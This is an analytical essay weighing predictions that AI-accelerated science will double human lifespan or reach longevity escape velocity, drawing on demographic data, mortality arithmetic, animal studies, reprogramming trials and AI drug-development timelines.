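# Will AI-driven science soon double human lifespan or reach longevity escape velocity?

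## What doubling lifespan and longevity escape velocity mean, and who predicts them

Radical life extension means human lives far longer than the longest on record, that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. Research on ageing became its own discipline only in the late 1980s, according to The Week's *The quest for immortality* (2026), and for years most people in the field tried to describe ageing rather than stop it. More recently, several leaders of AI companies and some futurists and ageing researchers have predicted that AI will speed up biological research enough to make radical life extension possible in a decade or two.

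Optimists about AI-driven science predict that human lifespan will double, to about 150 years, and that medicine will reach longevity escape velocity (LEV), the point at which it improves so fast that a person's remaining life expectancy no longer shrinks as they age. Many demographers, biologists and drug developers think both very unlikely. The two sides often use the same words for different quantities.

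### What could double

The life expectancy reported in the news is usually period life expectancy, which is the average age at death of an imaginary group of people who face the death rates of one calendar year throughout their lives. A baby born in 2026 who lives to 80 will face the death rates of 2106 at that age, not those of 2026. Cohort life expectancy is the average age at death of the people born in a given year. It is higher than the period figure if death rates keep falling during their lives, but it is partly a forecast while any of them are still alive.

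Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that any member of a species has reached. Healthspan is the number of years a person spends free of serious disease and disability.

"Doubling lifespan" could mean doubling any of these. The science writer Andrew Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, gives a life expectancy of 73.2 years for the world in 2023 and a little over 80 for rich countries, so a doubled average would be about 146 years worldwide and a little over 160 in rich countries. A doubled maximum would be 244. Doubling healthspan, say from 65 years to 130, would by itself take people past Calment's record. Aubrey de Grey, the computer scientist turned biologist who introduced the idea of escape velocity, treats the distinction between healthspan and lifespan as unimportant. He told The Week that longer life is simply a side effect of longer health.

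The choice of measure also determines how soon anyone could tell that lifespan had doubled. Period life expectancy can change within a year, because it depends only on that year's deaths. A record lifespan can be confirmed only once someone has lived that long, and a person who is 110 today cannot turn 150 before 2066. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, faced a similar problem when de Grey suggested a longevity prize in 2007. The New Yorker reported in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) that there was no obvious way to compare therapies without waiting for the participants to die.

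In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's yearly risk of death grows exponentially with age. By modern figures, the risk rises roughly 10% with each year of age, so it doubles about every seven years. If medicine halved death rates at every age, each person would have the risk of someone seven years younger, and life expectancy would rise by only about seven years. To add 80 years this way, death rates at every age would have to fall by a factor of about 3,000.

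Slowing the rise in the risk of death with age is a much more efficient way to extend life. In a population where that risk is 1% a year at age 60 and grows by 10% with each year of age, the median age at death is about 79. If the risk started at the same level in infancy but grew by only 5% with each year of age, the median would be about 145. Serious proposals for doubling lifespan therefore aim to slow or reverse ageing itself, rather than to cure particular diseases.

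### Escape velocity and its arithmetic

De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, began by noting that period life expectancy oddly leaves out all the medical progress that will happen during a person's life. He complained that the economists he was reviewing had not considered what would happen if death rates at each age fell by more than 2% a year. In his own scenario they fall by about 10% a year, which cancels the roughly 10% rise in a person's risk of dying from being a year older. He called this pace "actuarial escape velocity" and compared the person to someone who has jumped off a cliff wearing a jet pack, which only delays the landing unless it is strong enough to overcome gravity.

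For example, if a 60-year-old has a 1% risk of dying this year and medicine makes no progress, their yearly risk *t* years from now is 0.01 × exp(0.1*t*). If death rates at every age instead fall by a fraction *r* each year, the exponent becomes (0.1 − *r*)*t*.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Yearly risk of death at 90 | Median remaining life at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 21 years |
| 2% | 11% | 23 to 24 years |
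| 5% | 4.5% | 30 years |
| 10% | 1% | 69 years |

Going from no progress to 5% a year, half the required speed, gives this person about nine more years, and going from 5% to the full 10% gives another 39.

People would still die after reaching escape velocity. At a constant risk of 1% a year, half of these 60-year-olds would be dead by 129, and about one in 12,000 would live to 1,000. The outcome also depends heavily on a person's age when the fast progress begins, because their yearly risk of death stays where it was at that point. An 80-year-old in the same population starts at about 7% a year and has a median of nine years left. A 40-year-old starts at about 0.14% and has a median of some 500 years left. De Grey had this effect in mind when he wrote that the first 1,000-year-old is probably only five to ten years younger than the first 150-year-old. These figures are too optimistic for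 the young, because accidents and violence do not follow Gompertz's curve and medicine may do little about them.

The definition is demanding because progress must never stop. To hold the 60-year-old's risk at 1% until the age of 129, medicine would have to cut the death rate at 129 to a thousandth of what the curve implies. De Grey argues that this doesn't have to happen all at once. If a first generation of therapies gave people 30% more healthy life, researchers would have another 20 years to produce a second generation for them, and so on. He repeated the argument to The Week in July 2026, adding that it works only because he expects therapies to repair the body's accumulated damage. Slowing the damage would do little for people who are already old.

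A looser definition than de Grey's has become more common. Steele describes LEV as a future time when life expectancy rises by more than one year per year. The two definitions agree if death rates fall at the same pace at all ages. On Gompertz's curve, a uniform fall of 10% a year raises life expectancy by one year per year, and a fall of 2% raises it by about two and a half months, close to the "couple of months" Steele gives for recent trends. The definitions differ when progress is uneven across ages. Saving children's lives greatly raises life expectancy at birth but does nothing for a 70-year-old. So a country could in principle meet the looser definition for a while even as its old people's remaining life expectancy kept shrinking.

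### Amodei's argument in five premises

The most careful case for a doubling is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. His argument can be divided into five premises.

1. Human biology permits a life of 150 years. Amodei points to drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and to turtles that live for 200 years, and concludes that humans are not at a theoretical limit.

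2. A century of ordinary research would get there. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so a second doubling would be "on trend". He grants that the first one came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and that slowing ageing will take different methods. In a footnote he says that this is one place where he is willing to trust the statistical trend anyway.

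3. AI compresses that century about tenfold. He reckons that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have, and many of the discoveries do not depend on one another. A vast supply of talented AI researchers could therefore make them at ten times the rate or more, and deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical of a century in a single year, because cells, animals and laboratory equipment set a pace of their own.

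4. Clinical trials and regulation leave most of the gain intact. Trials are slow, in his account, largely because most new drugs barely work and it takes huge studies to detect the benefit. The COVID vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months. Ageing is harder, since it plays out over decades. He guesses that what researchers need most is a reliable biomarker of ageing, meaning a measurement that shows quickly whether a treatment has changed how fast someone ages, and one that a treatment cannot improve without improving the person.

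5. Further gains then arrive in time. Once lifespan is 150, he writes, "we may be able to reach 'escape velocity'", and most people now alive could live as long as they want. He adds that there is "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible".

The conclusion depends on all of these assumptions, and the second has the least support. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, a gain of 35 years. Another 35 would bring the average to 110. Reaching 150 requires assuming that the ratio will repeat rather than the number of years, and Amodei gives no reason to prefer the ratio. If a century of research without AI would raise the average to 110, then a tenfold acceleration would only bring that average sooner.

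The argument for doubling also mixes average and maximum lifespan. The figure of 150 is twice the present life expectancy, which is an average, while the rats and turtles are evidence about maximum lifespan. Predicting an average of 150 is a far stronger claim than predicting that somebody will eventually reach 150, because such an average would mean that a great many people lived well beyond that age.

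The essay's 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. In 2024 he thought this could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. On an aggressive timeline, he put the whole list of medical advances 7 to 12 years away, which would be 2031 to 2036. He says the list has no rigorous method behind it and will almost certainly prove wrong in the details. He adds in another footnote that people might double the human lifespan within the period without knowing it yet, because they would have to wait for treated people to reach 150.

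He made a similar prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Technology in the World / Davos 2025*, he guesses that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in biology in five or ten "if we really get this AI stuff right", and warns that this is "not a very exact science". He thought it "not at all crazy" that a century of human research could double lifespan, and said that with AI "we may be able to get" there in five to ten years. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* leaves most of this hedging out of its headline but quotes it in the article, along with the demographer S. Jay Olshansky's wish that people would stop promising lives of 120 or 150 years.

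Amodei seems to have come closest to naming a year in a second Davos conversation, with the editor of The Economist. Zurich Insurance sponsored it and posted it as *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025). One set of online notes, *I would bet even odds that by 2037*, has a heading that gives lives of 150 years a 50% chance by 2037. The paraphrase under the heading is less confident, saying it is possible that people might live to 140 or 150 by 2037 if advanced AI exists by 2027. Since the notes are not verbatim, the Davos transcript is the better guide to how confident he was.

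### Who else predicts what, and by when

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, has been giving dates for longevity escape velocity (LEV) for longer than anyone in the AI industry. In an interview from the early 2010s, which Fight Aging! excerpted in *A Look at Some of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions on Longevity*, he told baby boomers to hang on for another 15 years, until medicine was adding a year of life expectancy every year. That pointed to the late 2020s. He later wrote in Fortune that "the most diligent and informed people" would reach LEV by around 2030, and that tiny medical robots in the bloodstream would largely overcome ageing by the end of the 2030s. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he put the date at around 2032. His forecast has slipped by only a few years in more than a decade, so it can soon be tested.

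He bases his prediction mostly on computing. The amount of computation that a dollar buys has grown exponentially since 1939. He expects human-level AI by 2029, and thinks AI will then simulate biology well enough to test billions of molecular sequences against cancer, Alzheimer's and ageing. In 2025 he said that for each year a diligent person lives, scientific progress already gives back up to four months. In June 2026 he put the figure at about five months, as reported in Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever* (2026). For his prediction to hold, it must reach twelve months by 2032.

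Kurzweil's figure of five months a year is hard to credit as a measurement. It is about double the recent trend in life expectancy, and although he means it for people who take unusual care of themselves, his talk included no calculation to support it. In an interview carried by Jefferson Public Radio (2025), his examples were his own diabetes, which he controls with an external artificial pancreas, and his heart disease. The treatments for both are good, but they are not evidence that he is ageing more slowly. Kurzweil does not promise immortality, and Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, points out that most attempts at rejuvenation are still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies.

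Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist who studies ageing and has had early access to OpenAI's models, is nearly as optimistic. In the interview *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, on the podcast FoundMyFitness, he says he expects LEV in about 8 to 10 years and a complete reversal of ageing in 15, or 20 at most. He advises people to "try not to die for the next 10 years". Unlike Kurzweil, he dwells on clinical trials, which he regards as the most critical question. He proposes using a "digital twin", a computer model of one person's genes, metabolism, immune system and much else, detailed enough to predict how that person would react to a drug. He thinks such twins could shorten trials from years to months or even weeks. According to the podcast's notes, no validated twin of this kind yet exists for consumers. The notes also list Kurzweil's forecasts among the influences on Unutmaz's thinking,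 so the two men's similar dates should not count as independent estimates.

De Grey himself expects LEV later. The Methuselah Foundation, which he co-founded in 2003, set out to "make 90 the new 50 by 2030". In his 2004 paper he was more cautious, saying that effective human therapies were at least 25 years away and perhaps 100. His most recent figure, given to the podcaster Peter McCormack, is a 50/50 chance of LEV within 12 to 15 years. He reaches this estimate by dividing the damage of ageing into seven categories and asking how near medicine is to repairing each, not by extrapolating from computers. Stem-cell therapies and drugs that clear away worn-out cells are in trials, he told The Week, while mutations in mitochondria (the cell's power plants) and the stiffening of the material between cells remain tough problems. He also told McCormack that AI cannot replace the biological experiments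 that nobody has yet done. If he is right, Kurzweil and Unutmaz are counting on AI to speed up work that was not the main obstacle.

Other well-known figures make different claims. Steele quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, as saying that AI could help end disease "maybe within the next decade or so". This is a prediction about disease rather than age at death, and unless ageing itself counts as a disease, people in a world without disease could still grow frail in their eighties and nineties. In January 2026, Elon Musk called longevity a solvable problem, and not a particularly hard one. Fortune (2026) reported his reasoning, which rests on a guess about mechanism. He argued that all parts of the body age in step, so something must keep them synchronised, and whoever finds that program can change it.

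Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur, has probably done more than any scientist to bring the subject to a wide public. His strict and heavily measured health regimen, Blueprint, relies on diet, supplements and other existing measures. De Grey welcomes the attention, but he told The Week that such measures help people to live longer in better health, "but only a little bit longer".

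## Whether human biology allows a doubled lifespan

Amodei expects a century of research to double life expectancy again because the last century of research nearly did. But most of that gain came from preventing deaths among the young, and few people in rich countries die young today, so medicine cannot repeat the gain there in the same way.

Preventing deaths before 50 would now add little to average lifespan. Suppose life expectancy is 75 and the yearly risk of death grows by 10% with each year of age, as in a simple Gompertz model. About 4.5% of people would die before 50, and preventing all of those deaths would raise life expectancy by less than two years. Any further gain would have to come from people over 50. To add 70 years by lowering death rates at every age, those rates would have to fall about 1,100-fold.

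Halving the rate of ageing would raise the same population's life expectancy from 75 to about 136 years. A near-doubling is therefore possible in theory. But nobody achieved that slowing in the twentieth century, so the past rise in life expectancy is not evidence that anyone can.

### The slowdown since 1990

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky, who objects to promises of 150-year lives, predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow even if medicine advanced faster. He thought it "highly unlikely" that average life expectancy would ever pass 85. It took 34 years to get the data to test his prediction, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

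He and three colleagues published the result in 2024 as *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. They define "radical life extension" as a sustained rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per year, which some demographers had expected to continue. They studied deaths from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest: Japan, South Korea, Australia and five in Europe (Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Italy and France). Gains slowed everywhere except in South Korea and Hong Kong, probably because their big improvements came late. The United States did worst. In Hong Kong, 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100, compared with averages of 5.1% and 1.8% across all ten populations.

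*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the news site Lifespan.io, reports the paper's estimates of how far death rates must fall to add a year to life expectancy. Women's death rates would have to fall by 20.3% to raise their life expectancy from 88 to 89, and men's by 9.5% to raise theirs from 82 to 83. On Gompertz's curve, each extra year requires a cut of about 9.5%, so the men's figure is as expected. The women's is about twice that, which suggests that an extra year may already require a larger cut for the longest-lived people than the simple curve implies. For life expectancy to reach 110, about 70% of women would have to live to 100, according to TIME's *Don’t Expect to Live Significantly Longer, at Least Not in This Century*.

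Aubrey de Grey accepted the paper's data but criticised its title. He told Lifespan.io that the paper, like many before it, shows that lifespans will rise by no more than about another decade without breakthroughs against ageing, but gives no reason to call such breakthroughs implausible. Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called the paper a compelling account of the recent past. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, made a similar point in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Nobody was treating ageing between 1990 and 2019, so data from those years cannot show how treating it would affect lifespan.

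Olshansky and his colleagues concede most of this. They claim that radical life extension is implausible this century *unless* medicine can slow biological ageing. They write that their limits "are not brick walls for longevity" and compare the present limit to glass. The study is strong evidence against Amodei's second premise, that ordinary progress would double life expectancy again, but it provides very little evidence about his first, that human biology permits a life of 150 years.

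Austad and Olshansky have had a bet on that question since 2000, when Austad wagered that the first person to reach 150 was already alive. Both agreed that he could win only if geroscience, the attempt to prevent many diseases at once by slowing ageing itself, produced a breakthrough by about the middle of this century. Austad remains optimistic, but his bet requires only one person to reach 150 by 2150, while Amodei's doubling would make 150 the average lifespan.

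Olshansky's figures are for period life expectancy, which can stall for a few years and recover. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, grouped people by year of birth instead. People born in 1900 lived to 62 on average and those born in 1938 to about 80, according to the Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly*. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by about 0.46 years with each successive birth year. At that pace, people born in 1980 would have had a life expectancy of 100.

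Andrade and his co-authors used six methods to forecast the remaining deaths of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Under these forecasts, life expectancy rises by 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37% to 52% slower than for earlier generations, and no generation in the study lives to 100 on average. Most of the slowdown has already happened. In Switzerland, falling mortality among children under five used to add 0.24 years per birth year and now adds 0.07, while the contribution from people over 60 has barely changed (0.11 before, 0.09 now). Even doubling the forecast rate of improvement at every age gave a total Swiss gain of 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 for the earlier generations.

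The size of the slowdown is less certain than its existence. Several of the forecasting methods underestimated lifespans when tested on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose actual lifespans could be checked. The largest underestimate could explain 79% of the gap between the forecast and the old trend.

Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, are more hopeful. They divided 13 countries in Western Europe into 450 regions and found that the slowdown in life expectancy gains after 2005 was mostly in the regions that were already behind. In the top tenth of regions, life expectancy in the 2010s was still rising by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women, slightly less than in the 1990s. If those regions have not reached a limit, others can probably catch up. But two and a half months a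 year is only about a fifth of the pace that the looser definition of LEV requires.

### Whether there is a fixed limit

Average lifespan could stall even if there were no maximum, and demographers have debated the maximum separately. Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg argued in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (2016) that the age of the world's oldest people stopped rising around the turn of the century. Vijg told Scientific American that critics called the three of them charlatans and their data flawed, but never found any flaws.

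The main evidence against a fixed limit on human lifespan comes from the very old. In *The plateau of human mortality* (2018), Elisabetta Barbi and colleagues studied Italians aged 105 and over and concluded that the yearly risk of death stops rising at about that age and stays near 50%. If so, a person could in principle live past any given age. Saul Newman replied the same year that a small number of wrongly recorded ages could create such a plateau in the data even if the risk keeps rising.

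Whether the risk of death levels off in extreme old age hardly matters for the question of doubling. If the risk stays at 50% a year, a person of 110 has about one chance in a trillion of reaching 150. Such a plateau would mean that lifespan has no fixed limit, but almost nobody would live far past the present record without treatment.

The more important question is how long people could live if medicine did treat ageing. Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate this in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* by imagining that medicine had removed every cause of ageing except somatic mutations, the errors that accumulate in the DNA of the body's cells during life. They kept somatic mutations because these are so hard to undo.

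They first calculate survival for people who do not age and always face the same risk of death as a 30-year-old in Switzerland, about 1 in 2,500 a year. If λ is that risk, half the population dies within ln 2/λ years, or 1,759 years.

The model then adds cell death from mutations. If an organ starts with *K* cells and loses a fraction μ of them each year, it has *K* × exp(−μ*t*) left after *t* years, and the person dies when too few remain. The estimate of μ combines the number of mutations that each type of cell gains per year with the chance that a mutation is lethal. It is about 0.24% a year for neurons in the brain's cortex and 0.26% for heart muscle cells. The model assumes that the body replaces neither. The typical brain fails at 198 years, when by this formula it has lost about 38% of its neurons, and the typical heart fails at 212. Liver cells divide to replace those that die, so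 the typical liver lasts more than 37,000 years even without help from stem cells. The lining of the airways lasts over 4,000 years.

Since a person needs all of these organs, the paper multiplies their survival curves together and gets a median lifespan of 156 years. That assumes the organs fail independently. The median could be anywhere from 146 to 194 years, depending on how strongly the failures are correlated.

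This is close to Amodei's 150, but it assumes complete success against everything else that makes people age. Partial success would give a lower figure. The model also holds the risk of death from all other causes, including cancer, at the level of a 30-year-old. This makes the result too high, because mutations cause cancer and it becomes far more common with age. On the other hand, the model uses a chance of lethal mutation near the top of the plausible range, which makes the result too low. Varying that number alone can change the survival times by a factor of ten or more. Nobody can check the model directly, because no animal ages through mutations alone.

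Efimov and colleagues say that their figures fall well short of the hopes for longevity escape velocity (LEV). In their model, if medicine fixed everything except mutations, people would still age and die, only later. The model does not rule out LEV, because it excludes any future ability to replace neurons, transplant organs or slow the mutations. If these figures are right, the later generations of therapy that de Grey counts on would above all have to treat the brain. Efimov and colleagues suggest that replacing neurons may be the only way to live past 150.

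### What animals show

Amodei's evidence comes from rats given drugs and from long-lived turtles, but the most reliable drug results come from mice. The US National Institute on Aging's Interventions Testing Program tests each drug at three sites on genetically varied mice of both sexes, and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

*Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) reviews the programme's results. Fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened life, nine of them only in males. Rapamycin, which suppresses a cell-growth pathway, has the largest effect of any single drug. It added 23% to the median lifespan of males and 26% to that of females. Rapamycin combined with the diabetes drug acarbose added 29% in males, the largest increase the programme has found.

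These figures are for median lifespan in mice, while Amodei's are for maximum lifespan in rats, so they do not contradict him directly. But they suggest that his upper figure, a 50% gain, is generous. If people responded as well as the best mice, a life expectancy of 80 would become about 103. De Grey expected much less from drugs that imitate a restricted diet. He argued in 2004 that these drugs would give long-lived species roughly the same number of extra months as short-lived ones, not the same percentage.

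Genetic changes and restricted diets seem to extend life less in species closer to humans, though this comparison covers only a few species. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, as *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* notes. The best-known life-extending mutation in mice, which stunts growth, adds a little over 40%. But *Inflated expectations* (Gems, Okholm and Lemoine, 2024) points out that growth hormone defects lengthen the lives of mice but not of people. Eating less extends life reliably in rodents, but only one of two long studies in rhesus monkeys found that it did.

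In mice, rapamycin works about as well when treatment starts late in middle age as when it starts early, which is better news for people who are already middle-aged. Researchers had assumed that treatment would have to start before damage built up over adult life.

Turtles show that an animal with a backbone can live for two centuries, but not that a treatment could give an adult of another species the same lifespan. Long-lived animals may simply have different bodies. Among mammals, for example, the species that live longest also accumulate mutations most slowly.

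In 2004, de Grey proposed a much harder test. Researchers would take mice of a long-lived strain that had already lived two-thirds of their normal lifespan and triple the time they had left, lengthening their total lifespan by about 67%. He thought this would probably be done within ten years with funding of perhaps $100 million a year. Twenty-two years later, no result in the review by Austad and colleagues comes close to that goal.

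### Where ageing researchers disagree

Many hopes for a larger effect now rest on reprogramming, which aims to make old cells young again. David Sinclair, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, believes that ageing is largely a loss of information. In his theory, the DNA stays mostly intact, but the epigenome, which controls which genes each cell uses, degrades (summarised in Griffin, 2026, *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*).

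In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka turned adult cells back into stem cells by switching on four genes. Doing this in a living body would be disastrous, because the cells would lose their specialized functions. Sinclair's laboratory left out the gene most closely linked to cancer and switched on the other three for a limited time. In 2020 it reported that this "partial reprogramming" had regenerated neurons and reversed vision loss in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

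*World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that the first human trial began in June 2026. Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, uses a virus to carry the three genes into one eye. The patient then takes the antibiotic doxycycline daily for eight weeks to keep the genes switched on. The company plans to treat up to 18 people, 12 of them with glaucoma.

In October it presented data on the first three patients, all of whom received the lowest dose. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the treatment appears safe so far and that two of the three show early signs of better vision. These results are encouraging, but three patients are too few to establish that the treatment works. *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (DeepTech, 2026), a Chinese report on the data, adds that the improvements were at particular points in the visual field on day 56.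 It is not yet known whether they last once the patients stop taking doxycycline, or whether the patients also do better on an eye chart.

Success in the eye would not mean that reprogramming extends life. The company's chief scientific officer, Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, told Ledford that it hopes to rejuvenate whole bodies someday but is "not there now". Matt Kaeberlein, a biologist who co-founded the longevity company Optispan, sees a big upside but thinks there is a high potential for catastrophic side effects, since cells reprogrammed too far may become cancerous. In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, the cancer biologist A. M. Shorrocks and co-authors doubt that reprogramming or any other prominent proposal will let people live as long as they like, partly because the body is so tightly integrated. Even if Sinclair is right about the epigenome, reprogramming would leave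 the mutations in place. The mutation model's rough estimate is that people with "mostly intact" DNA could live to about 156.

Kaeberlein generally takes a middle position. He told Lifespan.io that without any treatment of ageing, human lifespan seems limited to about 120 to 130 years for individuals and an average of close to 100 for a population. He thinks medicine must target ageing to go much beyond these limits, but that doing so may not be enough. With Austad and Miller, he argues that research on ageing now deserves the same urgency as research on individual diseases.

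Gems and colleagues think the rush to develop treatments is premature. They argue that the optimism of the 1990s rested on findings that later, more careful work undermined. Results in monkeys were disappointing, and neither oxidative damage nor the shortening of telomeres (the caps on chromosomes) turned out to be a major cause of ageing. They say much of the field then decided that ageing was too complicated to explain and began testing treatments anyway, instead of looking for a better theory. They point to resveratrol, a supposed anti-ageing compound on which the drug company GlaxoSmithKline lost $720 million.

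Gems and colleagues compare ageing research with DNA sequencing. Two chemists worked out the principle of a fast new sequencing method in 1997, and engineers then spent ten years and a lot of money making it work. The same effort in 1987, before the principle was known, would probably have been wasted. Gems and colleagues cannot find an equivalent idea in ageing research.

The mouse experiments are a fair reply to part of this, because rapamycin extends the lives of mice even though scientists have no agreed theory of ageing. But this kind of trial and error seems unlikely to double the human lifespan. The best drug combination so far has extended the lives of male mice by 29%, and no drug has yet been shown to slow ageing in people.

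## Whether AI can speed up the research and the clinical trials

Amodei expects AI to find treatments far stronger than any that now work in mice, because he thinks biology mainly lacks talented researchers. His main example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. By his account, they took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. He adds that many such discoveries came from scrappy projects that nobody expected much of, which suggests that ingenuity was scarcer than money.

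Biologists often object that AI can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that he means a "virtual biologist" that would design experiments, use laboratory robots or human assistants to run them, and invent new measurement methods.

He concedes that some obstacles would remain. Cells can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human ones take years or decades. Biologists have plenty of data, but little of it isolates one effect from the thousands of other processes in a cell. The body's chemistry is also so interconnected that it is hard to change one part predictably. He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with better tests in cells.

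CRISPR supports only half of his case. A clever enough AI might have spotted its use in 1990, though that is easy to say now that everyone knows which of the many odd features of bacteria was worth pursuing. But researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators did not approve the first medicine based on it, a treatment for sickle-cell disease, until 11 years later. Faster discovery would have done little to shorten the patient trials that took up part of that time.

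AI has since begun to make discoveries of the kind he describes. Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that in September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. If it works as an editing tool, it could help research on ageing and many diseases. But it is not a treatment for either, and one discovery can't establish a tenfold rate.

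Drug companies are less impressed so far. Angelo (2026), in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*, reported in March that Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, finds AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, which sells the sickle-cell treatment, said his company had evaluated about 50 AI firms that were set to analyse 10,000 compounds. According to Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, none of them produced a viable drug on its own. This is a fair criticism of the tools those firms were selling, but it is weaker evidence against the virtual biologist, which would do a much wider job.

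### The arithmetic of a faster path

Suppose a new drug needs four years of laboratory work and seven years of clinical trials. These numbers are illustrative, but their total of 11 years is within the 10 to 12 that Shrivastav gives for drug development.

| | Laboratory work | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 years | 7 years | 11 years | none |
| Laboratory work ten times faster | 0.4 years | 7 years | 7.4 years | 1.5 times |
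| Trials cut to one year | 4 years | 1 year | 5 years | 2.2 times |
| Both | 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 8 times |

Doing the laboratory work ten times faster would help less than cutting the trials to one year. Even if the laboratory work took no time, the whole path would be only 1.6 times faster. So even if Amodei's third premise is true, and AI compresses a century of research about tenfold, patients would benefit little unless his fourth is also true, that trials and regulation preserve most of the gain.

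A longer path also gives researchers fewer chances to learn from patients and try again. In ten years, they could complete one full round if each took 7.4 years, or seven if each took 1.4 years. Amodei thinks "a few tries" will be enough, with each drug taking about a year from start to finish. Longevity escape velocity would be harder to reach on the slower path because it depends on successive generations of therapies.

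He gives two reasons to expect shorter trials. The first is that very effective drugs are easier to test. This is statistically sound, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. But a smaller trial isn't always shorter. The COVID vaccines, his own example, worked extremely well and still went through very large trials. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial enrolled more than 43,000 people. It was quick because COVID was spreading fast, so within months enough participants had caught it to show a difference between the vaccine and placebo groups.

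Trials also have to be large enough to detect rare side effects, however well the drug works. A trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. Regulators would accept far fewer serious risks in a drug that healthy people might take for decades than they accept in a drug for dying patients.

Amodei's second reason is that many trials can run in parallel. With enough volunteers, doctors and money, this would bring more drugs to patients. But it would not bring the first drug any sooner, and trials can't run in parallel when researchers need the result of one to design the next.

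### What AI-designed drugs have done so far

Rentosertib is among the most advanced drugs to come from AI-driven discovery. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three or four years. Three approved drugs slow the disease but none stops it, according to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

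The phase 2a trial, which mainly tested safety, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine reported that patients on the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, could breathe out 98.4 ml more air on average at the end than at the start, while patients on placebo lost 20.3 ml. The gain is striking because existing drugs for the disease only slow the loss. But each group had only about 18 people, and seven patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*. Four of the seven were also taking one of the standard drugs, which may have contributed.

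AI sped up the early work. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for preclinical testing. The company's *AI Meets IPF* (2025) gives an average of 13 months across the company's projects, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. Testing the TNIK inhibitor has taken much longer. The company chose the molecule in early 2021, and phase 3 began only in July 2026.

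The phase 3 trial is also a good test of the claim that better drugs need smaller trials. It will enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks, according to Drug Target Review. Boehringer Ingelheim's nerandomilast, the newest of the three approved drugs, needed 1,177 patients in its phase 3 trial. That trial also measured the drug's effect over 52 weeks, AJMC (2025) reported. So Insilico is using about a quarter as many patients, but the treatment period is no shorter because doctors need a year to see how far the disease has progressed.

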